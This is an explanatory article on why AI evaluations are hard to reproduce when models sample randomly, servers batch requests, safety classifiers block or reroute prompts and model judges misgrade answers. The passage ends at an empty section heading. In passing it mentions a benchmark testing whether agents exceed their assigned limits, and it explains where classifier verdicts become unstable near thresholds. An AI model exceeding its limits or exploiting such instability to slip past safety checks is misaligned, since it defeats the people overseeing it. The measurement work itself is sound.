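# Nondeterministic safety layers and the reproducibility of AI evaluations

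## The parts of an AI system under test, and three meanings of a repeatable result

In an AI evaluation, someone sends an AI system a set of inputs, collects the outputs and scores them by a rule. Companies run evaluations to decide whether a new version is fit for release, and governments and outside researchers run them to check companies' claims. Both uses assume that a second run would confirm the results of the first.

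Two features of current systems make that hard to guarantee. A language model, the kind of program behind most of today's AI products, can answer the same question differently each time. Developers also often surround the model with safety layers, which are components outside the main model that can block, alter or reroute a request or an answer for safety reasons. A tester may therefore get back the model's answer, part of an answer, nothing, or an answer from a different model. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft guide to automated testing in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

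### The path of one test prompt

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents its arrangement in enough detail to follow a prompt through it. Other companies may order the parts differently or disclose less. Suppose the prompt is a harmless question from an introductory security course about why a program that accepts over-long input is open to attack.

The question first goes to a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Anthropic help page for users of its apps, explains that these checks run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, as well as the typed message. If a test prompt triggers a web search, the classifier's input can therefore change between runs even when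 the prompt's wording stays the same.

If the classifier flags the question, the program that sent it gets an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the response has a success code, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. A label usually names one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger every category except reasoning extraction. If flagged, the security student's question would be a false positive, meaning a harmless request or answer that a safety classifier flags.

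If the classifier lets the question through, the main model answers it. The two are separate pieces of software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company sells Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same specifications, without them.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. This process, called sampling, makes the output stochastic, or random by design. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates: at temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the stronger one is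 picked in about 62% of draws at T = 2, 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its share approaches 100%. One unusual draw early in an answer can change everything after it, because the model conditions each token on the ones before. Testers often set the temperature to zero to make answers repeatable. Some variation remains even then, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

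A classifier can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, in documentation for an earlier generation of models, shows an example response that breaks off after one word of greeting, with no message explaining why. The company now tells developers to discard any such fragment. The main model can also decline on its own. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both kinds of refusal carry the same stop reason, and the category label identifies which classifier intervened. But the label can be empty when a refusal fits no named category, and then the tester may be unable to tell whether the model or a classifier declined.

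A flagged request may also go to a different, usually less capable model, which is called fallback. Whether this happens depends on how the tester reaches the system. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps. Programmers who use the company's software interface (the API) have to switch it on, and the server-side version is not available for large batches of requests submitted together. With default settings, the same security question, flagged in all three places, would get an answer from a second model in the app and a refusal in the other two.

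Smaller details also affect the result. When a classifier cuts off an answer, the second model continues from the text already written if the tester was receiving it word by word, but starts over if the tester asked for it in one piece. If the second model is overloaded, the tester gets the original refusal, so the outcome can depend on server load. For about an hour after a fallback, the system tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort and warns developers that the first model may be tried again at any time.

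The system's answers go to the harness, the software that sends the test prompts, collects the answers and computes the score. The harness can check some answers by rule, such as a number or a program that has to run. For open-ended answers, it usually uses a judge, a model that grades another model's answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists nondeterminism among the weaknesses of such judges, meaning they can give different outputs for identical inputs. Faults at this stage can affect the score more than everything before it. One Claude model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

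### What a tester outside the company can see

Users interact with the deployed system, which consists of the model, its safety layers and its serving software. An outside tester chooses the inputs and how to score the outputs, but can only partly see what happens in between.

| Part | What an API customer can see | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before the answer | That a refusal occurred and, usually, its category | Its score, threshold and version |
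| Main model | Its name, the settings sent, the text | How the servers run it |
| Classifier, during the answer | Where the text stopped | Its score, threshold and version |
| Fallback | Which model answered, and a record of each attempt | The default routing for each model and category |
| Harness and judge | Everything, if the tester runs them | Nothing, unless the judge is itself a hosted model |

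Testers learn least about the classifiers when a response passes them, because the response then includes no refusal details. A prompt that barely passed looks the same as one that was never close to the threshold, so testers cannot tell in advance which prompts are most likely to get a different result on the next run.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. This is sound advice, because someone measuring the most a model can do may want them off, while someone testing a product needs them on. But "on" can describe many different systems, with or without fallback and with different routing, so a later team could follow the record exactly and still test a different system.

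### When a rerun counts as the same result

The problem is most serious for regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to check that behaviour has not become worse. In conventional software, a test that passed yesterday and fails today usually means that something changed in between, although some tests, called flaky tests, both pass and fail on the same code. Anthropic's engineers suggest that an AI regression suite should pass almost every time, so that a drop signals a fault. They also point out that a task that passes on one run may fail on the next. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so a failure on the third attempt does not show that anything broke.

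So a tester needs to say what has to stay the same. Computing has a standard vocabulary for part of this. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for the field, awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked, and it defines three terms:

- **Repeatability** (same team, same experimental setup). The same people obtain the measurement again with the same procedure and measuring system, under the same conditions and in the same place.
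- **Reproducibility** (different team, same experimental setup). An independent group obtains it using the original authors' own artifacts, that is, their code, data and other materials.
- **Replicability** (different team, different experimental setup). An independent group obtains it with artifacts that it developed entirely by itself.

*SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging* (Ferro and Kelly, 2018) gives the first definition as it still stands but has the names of the other two reversed. ACM swapped those names in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so anyone comparing older papers with newer ones has to allow for the change. All three definitions refer to obtaining a measurement "with stated precision" on multiple trials, and none requires identical outputs.

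A deployed AI system fits these definitions awkwardly. The tester can share the prompts, the harness and the instructions to the judge, but the model and its classifiers stay on the company's servers, so the "same experimental setup" exists only as long as the company keeps it running unchanged. Even on the same day, two teams that send identical prompts could encounter different safety layers. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals", among other things, into its safeguards, and it grants some verified organisations looser restrictions on security work.

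The ACM terms also classify repetitions by who does the work and with what equipment, but they don't specify which part of the result has to match. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys the competing definitions and finds that authors use "result" for both the raw output of an experiment and the conclusion drawn from it. The paper separates three levels: the outcome, such as the labels a program assigns to images; the analysis, such as its error rate; and the interpretation, such as the claim that the program does as well as people. An experiment can be reproducible at any of these levels, and under Gundersen's definition independent investigators need only reach the same conclusion.

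For tests of deployed AI systems, the corresponding levels are the single outcome (the system refused this prompt), the rate of an outcome (the system refused 6% of harmless prompts) and the conclusion (version B is no worse than version A). In an invented example, a company has 100 harmless security questions and two versions of its system. It will release version B if B flags at most two more questions than A. It runs the whole test twice and changes nothing in between.

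| Version | Questions flagged, first run | Questions flagged, second run | Rate in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 17, 22, 41, 58, 90 | 3, 17, 35, 41, 66, 90 | 6% |
| B | 3, 17, 41, 72, 90 | 3, 17, 29, 41, 90 | 5% |

Between the two runs, the verdict flipped on four items for version A and two for version B. Both rates stayed the same, and the company releases B either way. But someone who reran only question 22 on version A to follow up a customer's complaint would have found nothing wrong.

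Identical outcomes guarantee identical rates, and identical rates for both versions guarantee the same decision under a fixed rule. But the same decision doesn't guarantee the same rates, nor do the same rates guarantee the same outcomes. A small change in one rate can also reverse a decision, while changes in both rates can leave it intact. If B had flagged eight questions in the first run and nine in the second, against six for A each time, a shift of one percentage point would have turned a release into a rejection. If the company had relaxed the classifier for both versions between the runs, so that A flagged three and B two, both rates would have changed but the decision would have stayed the same.

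Which level matters depends on the purpose. An engineer tracing a reported failure needs the same outcome to recur. For a published score, the rate needs to repeat, and for a release decision, the conclusion does. A matching rate can also hide whether the same tasks fail each time, which an engineer would want to know. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that, in tests of 14 models with five runs per task, the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. It points out that two equally accurate systems may fail differently, one on the same tasks every time, which a developer can fix, and the other on a different set each time. In the invented case, the failures on questions 3, 17, 41 and 90 are of the first kind, and the remaining failures are of the second. The comment does not single out safety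 layers as a cause, so its finding shows that outcomes vary but not how much of the variation a classifier adds.

A repeatable result can also be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, if a classifier blocks question 3 on every run and the harness marks the blocked answer as wrong, the score will understate the model's knowledge of security by the same amount each time.

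Safety layers could disturb all three levels in different ways. A classifier that gives inconsistent verdicts on borderline prompts changes single outcomes, perhaps without changing the rate. If the company retunes the classifier or sends flagged prompts to a weaker model, the rate can change even though the main model hasn't. The conclusion may be wrong when a layer affects the two versions differently. For instance, if only version B comes with the new classifier, a tester may attribute to the model a difference that the classifier caused. Which of these effects occur in practice?

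## Why the same input can give different outputs from a model or a safety classifier

A model's answers can vary because sampling is random by design, or because the computation comes out slightly differently from one run to the next. The software generates the random numbers for sampling from a starting value called a seed, so someone who runs a model on their own machine can fix the seed and repeat the same draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws, because the software then always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The remaining variation comes from the way computers add numbers.

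### How other people's traffic changes an answer

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. If a sum has more digits than fit, the computer rounds it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company from September 2025, gives two calculations that ought to agree:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
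- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first, the exact sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ has 22 significant digits. The usual format holds about 16, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so it isn't lost. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. The post adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

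A language model computes each token's score by adding very many numbers, so the order matters there too. The small programs that do this work on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, generally add in a fixed order as long as the inputs have the same shape. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, down to the last bit. For language models, it rejects the common explanation that the order changes because GPUs do many calculations in parallel and add up the results as they arrive.

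The shape changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can assign whole sums to each GPU core. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and then combine the parts. The two procedures round at different points, so they can give different results.

Users cannot control the batch size. A server groups more requests together when it is busy, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though the content of their requests does not affect it. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero, whatever type of processor they run on.

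The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every completion. At the next token, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences. The figure of 80 is less informative, because it comes from a single prompt with long answers, and many of the differences would not affect a grade, such as the one between the two birthplaces, which are both correct.

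### Why rounding matters only in close calls

A rounding difference can change a token only if the two leading candidates have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Processing the texts alone a second time changed no choices. Batching changed 62 of 32,640, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices in which the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

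The number format also matters. In a separate run on one type of GPU, batching changed 320 choices with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and 45 with float16, which keeps three more binary digits. It changed none with a 32-bit format, which used roughly twice as much memory and computation. Text length had an effect too. Batching shifted the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the choices at 256 tokens but in none at 512, so a tester who tried only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that the model was deterministic.

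Even if batching rarely changes any one token, it can often change a long answer. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that batching changes between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the point where two runs first differ. If each token in a 200-token answer had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, 45% of answers would differ somewhere. At 1.3%, 93% would. Real chances vary from token to token, but before training a model to make fewer close choices between tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of its answers to maths problems differed somewhere between lone and batched runs.

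Different wording often leads to the same final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that varying only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 problems (2.5%) in the same maths benchmark.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined how token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models on four types of GPU, placed exam questions in batches with other randomly chosen questions, and repeated each configuration 50 times. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar for all the models and GPUs.

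Rounding changes probabilities near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1 because of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If the first of two candidates scores d higher than the second, its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and a small change Δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)Δ. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the scores by similar amounts everywhere. If Δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001.

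Rounding can also change the output when sampling is on, even if the tester fixes the seed. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first candidate token if the number is below that token's probability. With a fixed seed, it draws the same number in both runs, say 0.51. If rounding makes the probability 0.50 in the first run and 0.525 in the second, the software picks that token only in the second run. *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when users fix the sampling settings and the seed.

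The studies differ on whether larger batches increase the variation in outputs. Variation grew with batch size in every model Fu and colleagues tested, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64 in their small model. A tester therefore can't assume that a lightly loaded server will give consistent outputs.

### What deterministic serving offers and what it costs

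Two widely used open-source programs for running models on servers, SGLang and vLLM, now have modes meant to prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines work. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal standard for such modes. A system is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and starting random state, on the same model and deployment configuration, produce scores and tokens that match to the last bit at every position both runs reach. Changes in batch size could break this rule, and so could the way servers split long prompts into pieces of varying size or reuse stored computations when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one.

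The researchers tested both programs on two models. The table shows how many pairs of score lists matched exactly when both programs used the same attention kernel, FlashAttention 3.

| Model | Software and mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Stored computations reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 14 of 14 |
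| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 11 of 14 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 10 of 14 |

A mismatch here may not change any token, but the modes worked fully for one model and failed for the other, so a tester who relies on such a mode should check it on the model under test. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, has a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

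Making inference deterministic has mostly made it slower. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on Qwen-3-8B, a smaller model than the one in its Feynman experiment. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. *CoRun* found that batch-invariant kernels could cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. The paper suggests this may be why deterministic serving is largely limited to debugging and verification.

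Deterministic inference may be getting faster. Xin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Their system keeps most of the fast kernels and holds constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Operators have to tune those choices to the expected traffic, because settings meant for one kind of traffic can be over four times slower on another.

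Even then, the guarantee covers only one configuration. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of GPUs also changes a model's answers under greedy decoding, especially for models that reason at length. A tester with downloadable weights can hold the configuration constant, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do so.

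Developers can't turn off sampling in some recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit the temperature and two related settings, and warns that some values return an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Developers also can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much it reasons. Any reasoning adds sampled tokens where two runs can diverge. Batch-invariant kernels alone would not make these models' answers repeatable, because tokens would still be sampled at random.

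### Three kinds of safety classifier

Safety classifiers are often language models or adapted from them, so the same rounding affects them. How much it matters depends on how the classifier produces a verdict. Anthropic doesn't say in its guides to refusals how its own classifiers do this, but three designs cover the main possibilities.

The simplest safety classifier processes the text once, in a forward pass, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The system flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.90. This involves no random draw, so only rounding can change the verdict on a given text.

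The two-candidate formula gives a rough idea of how close to the threshold a text must score for a small numerical shift to change its verdict. A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to d = 2.20. In the bfloat16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the gap between the top two scores typically shifted by about 0.08, and 99.9% of shifts were no larger than 0.375. If a classifier behaved like their small language model, a typical shift could change the verdict only for texts scoring between about 0.89 and 0.91, and a shift of 0.375 only for those between about 0.86 and 0.93. Nobody has shown that commercial classifiers have the same error, so these numbers are only illustrative.

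Moving the threshold closer to 1 would not remove the problem. Rounding changes the final score less near 1, but texts with quite different values of d also get almost the same score there. A shift in d that moves a text's score across the threshold changes the verdict wherever the threshold is.

In the second design, the classifier writes its verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the software samples that word, the classifier is fully stochastic. When the probability of "unsafe" is p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. With greedy decoding and a one-word verdict, the software picks whichever word has the higher score, so the design works like a threshold. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first is less predictable, because an early change in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

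Judges in evaluations often work this way, and Tamba (2026) tested some of them in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*. The harness, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Verdicts on borderline items then differed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. With greedy decoding, which restricts the judge to its top-ranked token at each step, one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between runs. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, but because the items were chosen for being borderline, this result doesn't show how often verdicts would change on ordinary prompts.

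The third design is a cascade, in which one check screens every text and sends uncertain cases to a second check that uses more compute. Suppose the first check sends a borderline question on in half of all runs. If the second check would flag that question 98% of the time, the system flags it in 49% of runs. If the second check would always clear it, the system never flags it. A cascade can therefore hide the instability of its first check on some prompts and expose it fully on others. The cascade is also random by design if either check samples its verdict.

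### Whether a one-pass classifier is deterministic in practice

There is good evidence that a classifier of the first kind is deterministic for all practical purposes. Repeating a forward pass under identical conditions gives identical results, and changing the batch affects only borderline cases. A one-pass classifier also makes a single decision about a text, whereas a model writing an answer makes hundreds, any of which can change the rest of the answer. Anthropic tells developers that resending a refused request to the same model "usually results in another refusal". The main model's own refusals seem fairly stable too. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that batching rarely caused genuine changes.

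The objection is largely right that a classifier will give the same verdict on the same text. The exceptions are texts that score near the threshold. These may be few in ordinary traffic but more common in a test of false positives, because such tests deliberately use harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. People outside the companies don't know how many texts fall near the threshold, because the companies don't publish the scores. Anthropic's "usually" doesn't show how many do either, because clear-cut cases could make up most refusals.

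But a tester who sends the same prompt twice often doesn't give the classifier the same text twice. A classifier that checks answers receives whatever the main model wrote this time. Suppose a model answers a security question with working code in three runs out of ten and with a verbal explanation in the other seven. If the classifier flags the code every time and the explanation never, it is perfectly consistent, yet the system flags the question in 30% of runs. In general, the chance of a flag for prompt x is

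P(flag | x) = Σ P(y | x) · f(x, y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and f is 1 if the classifier flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Even if f never changes, the result can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is the most important reply to the objection, because it doesn't depend on rounding or on borderline scores. It applies with particular force to models that always sample.

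Timing can also change a classifier's input. A classifier that checks an answer in progress may judge several fragments of increasing length, and it may flag an early fragment that would look harmless in the complete answer. If server speed affects where the fragments end, identical answers can get different verdicts. A system also needs a rule for when the classifier takes too long to respond. Under heavy load, letting the text through will cause missed detections, and blocking it will cause false positives.

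Earlier turns in a conversation become part of the input. Anthropic warns that if a developer leaves a refused turn in the history, further refusals will follow. A harness that sends ten questions in one conversation could therefore record ten refusals where a fresh conversation for each question would have produced one. If the first refusal happened by chance, the nine that follow from it are also due to chance.

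Replaying a saved conversation doesn't always give the model the same input. Anthropic ties the stored reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2 to the account that produced it. If an unconnected account sends the same conversation, the service removes that reasoning before the model receives it, and the request still succeeds. An outside team that replays another team's exact transcript may therefore be testing a different input without noticing.

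The company can separate these causes by running one fixed text through the classifier many times and then sending the original prompt to the whole system many times. The first test measures the classifier's own variation, and the second also includes variation in the text the classifier receives. Outsiders who can only send prompts can measure only the combined variation.

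## How error rates combine when a classifier filters a model and a judge scores the result

With so many sources of variation, it is tempting to conclude that a system built from several random parts cannot be evaluated repeatably. The argument has four premises:

1. The model, the safety classifier and the judge all behave partly at random.
2. Each of them adds variance to the result, so more layers mean more variance.
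3. Their errors are independent, so over many checks they accumulate until something almost certainly goes wrong.
4. If single outcomes vary, the result of the evaluation cannot be repeatable.

The premise that the parts behave randomly is broadly true, since even a consistent classifier receives different texts when the model samples its answers. The other premises are weaker, and testing them takes some arithmetic.

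### From the model's violations to the published score

Suppose a model's answers violate the company's policy on a share m of the test prompts, and a safety classifier catches a share c of those violations. The violation rate of the deployed system is

v = m(1 − c).

A judge then grades what the system returned. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of violations that it marks as violations. Its specificity, t, is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as acceptable. The measured violation rate is

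o = s·v + (1 − t)(1 − v),

where the first term covers the violations the judge catches and the second covers the acceptable answers it wrongly marks. The table works this through for 10,000 prompts with m = 10%, c = 95%, s = 90% and t = 99%.

| | Model alone | Behind the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 1,000 | 50 |
| Violations the judge catches | 900 | 45 |
| Acceptable answers the judge marks as violations | 90 | about 100 |
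| True violation rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Measured violation rate | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Judge errors as a share of reported violations | 9% | 69% |

With the classifier in place, about two thirds of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes. The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but the second column has far fewer real violations and slightly more acceptable answers that the judge could wrongly flag. The classifier therefore cut the true violation rate twentyfold, but the measured rate fell only sevenfold.

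The same problem affects comparisons between versions. If a new classifier caught just 90% of violations, the true rate would double to 1%, but the measured rate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.9%.

According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge's errors raise the measured rate when the true rate is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t) and lower it when the true rate is above that threshold. Here the threshold is 9.1%. The model's own true rate of 10% happens to be close to that, so its measured rate is nearly right, but the filtered system's measured rate is almost three times its true rate of 0.5%.

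Real judges can be much less accurate than this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well systems withstand attempts to get past their safeguards, uses an ensemble of judges that missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a system that truly failed 0.5% of the time would appear to fail 38% of the time. The benchmark's documentation cautions against treating its absolute rates as precise, and its grades compare each system with a fixed reference under the same judges. If the judges have the same error rates on both, the comparison removes the constant part of the bias, but the errors still shrink every difference in failure rate to s + t − 1, or 46%, of its true size.

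### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows s and t can solve the second formula for v:

v = (o + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. In the worked example it gives 0.00445/0.89 = 0.5%, the true value. Lee and colleagues applied it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same estimator.

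The correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, is small. At J = 0 it has no answer, because, as the tutorial *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the test is then as likely to give a positive result for true cases as for the rest. In practice the tester also has to estimate s and t by having people label a sample of answers. If n is the number of test answers, k₀ the number of labelled acceptable answers and k₁ the number of labelled violations, the formula in Lee and colleagues gives the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

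[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − v)²·t(1 − t)/k₀ + v²·s(1 − s)/k₁] / J².

Halving J therefore quadruples the variance, other things being equal.

A strong filter makes the corrected violation rate imprecise even when the judge is good. In the example J is 0.89, but the correction subtracts a false-flag rate of 1% from a measured rate of only 1.4%. If t were estimated at 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%, and at 98.5% it would be below zero. With 1,000 labelled acceptable answers, the uncertainty in t alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, and sending more test prompts doesn't reduce it.

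*ScopeBench* (2026) shows how much a correction for judge error can depend on the runs used to measure that error. The benchmark tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a security assignment, and a judge reviews the runs in which an automatic check has found no violation. On a first set of 100 labelled runs, the judge's specificity, the share of acceptable runs it correctly left unflagged, was 65.4%. At least one human annotator had also marked eight of the nine runs it wrongly flagged. On a second set, drawn from the runs it was grading, its specificity was 90.5%. *ScopeBench* used the second figure, which implies that the judge wrongly flags 9.5% of acceptable runs. For one model the judge had flagged only 9.3% of runs, so the corrected rate fell slightly below zero and the adjusted result counted only the violations the automatic check had found. With the first figure, the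 corrected rate would have fallen below zero for six of the eight models.

Comparing two models is even riskier if the tester measures s and t on one and reuses them for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Sharing the calibration between models could reverse a biology comparison, leading the tester to pick the wrong model with confidence.

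The two papers differ on when the correction is safe. Lee and colleagues favour it because it stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that those rates can change from model to model. PPI++, the alternative that performed best in his simulations, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, but it generally needs new labels for each model under test. For a regression test, collecting those labels seems safer than assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, particularly if only one version has a new safety layer.

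### Why another layer can lower the variance

A pass/fail outcome that fails with probability q has variance q(1 − q), regardless of how many components produced it. The variance is greatest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as failure becomes impossible or certain, so a layer that makes failures rare also makes the outcome less variable. The chance that two independent runs on the same prompt disagree is 2q(1 − q), twice the variance, so it falls too.

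| Outcome | q | Variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone violates policy | 10% | 0.090 | 18% |
| Filtered system violates policy | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| Judge reports a violation by the filtered system | 1.4% | 0.014 | 2.8% |

The judge does add variance to the filtered system, but three components together still vary far less than the model alone.

A filter can also raise the variance. If a model always violates policy on some prompt, its behaviour there is repeatable, but a classifier that catches half of the violations at random makes the outcome vary between runs. Any filter lowers the variance if the model's violation rate, m, is at most one half. Above that, the filter has to catch more than 2 − 1/m of the violations to lower the variance, which is 89% when m is 90%.

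Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) saw both effects from one filter in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies, in front of a small language model and blocked every prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. On 720 harmful prompts, the share that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, which lowers the variance q(1 − q) from 0.20 to 0.02. On 250 harmless prompts, the share that got no answer rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, which raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.10. Adding a layer can therefore increase variance in a test for false positives while reducing it in a test for violations on the same system.

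These variances include differences between prompts, which don't make a rerun come out differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on the same question.

Only the second part matters to someone repeating a test with the same prompts. If prompt i fails with probability qᵢ, the expected share of verdicts that flip between two runs is the average of 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). This is at most 2q̄(1 − q̄), where q̄ is the overall failure rate. In the invented test of 100 security questions, version A flagged 6% of them in each run. If every question had a 6% chance of being flagged, about 11 verdicts would be expected to flip. Only four did, because four questions were flagged both times.

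A violation rate can be reproducible even when single outcomes vary. Over n independent prompts, the standard error of a rate q is √(q(1 − q)/n). For 1,000 prompts, this is 0.95 percentage points for the model alone, which has a 10% rate, and 0.22 points for the filtered system, which has a 0.5% rate. The filter makes the score steadier in absolute terms but much harder to estimate in proportion to its size. The standard error rises from about a tenth of the rate to nearly half, because 1,000 prompts now yield about five violations instead of 100. This makes it harder for a tester to tell whether failures have doubled.

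### Hidden causes and shared errors

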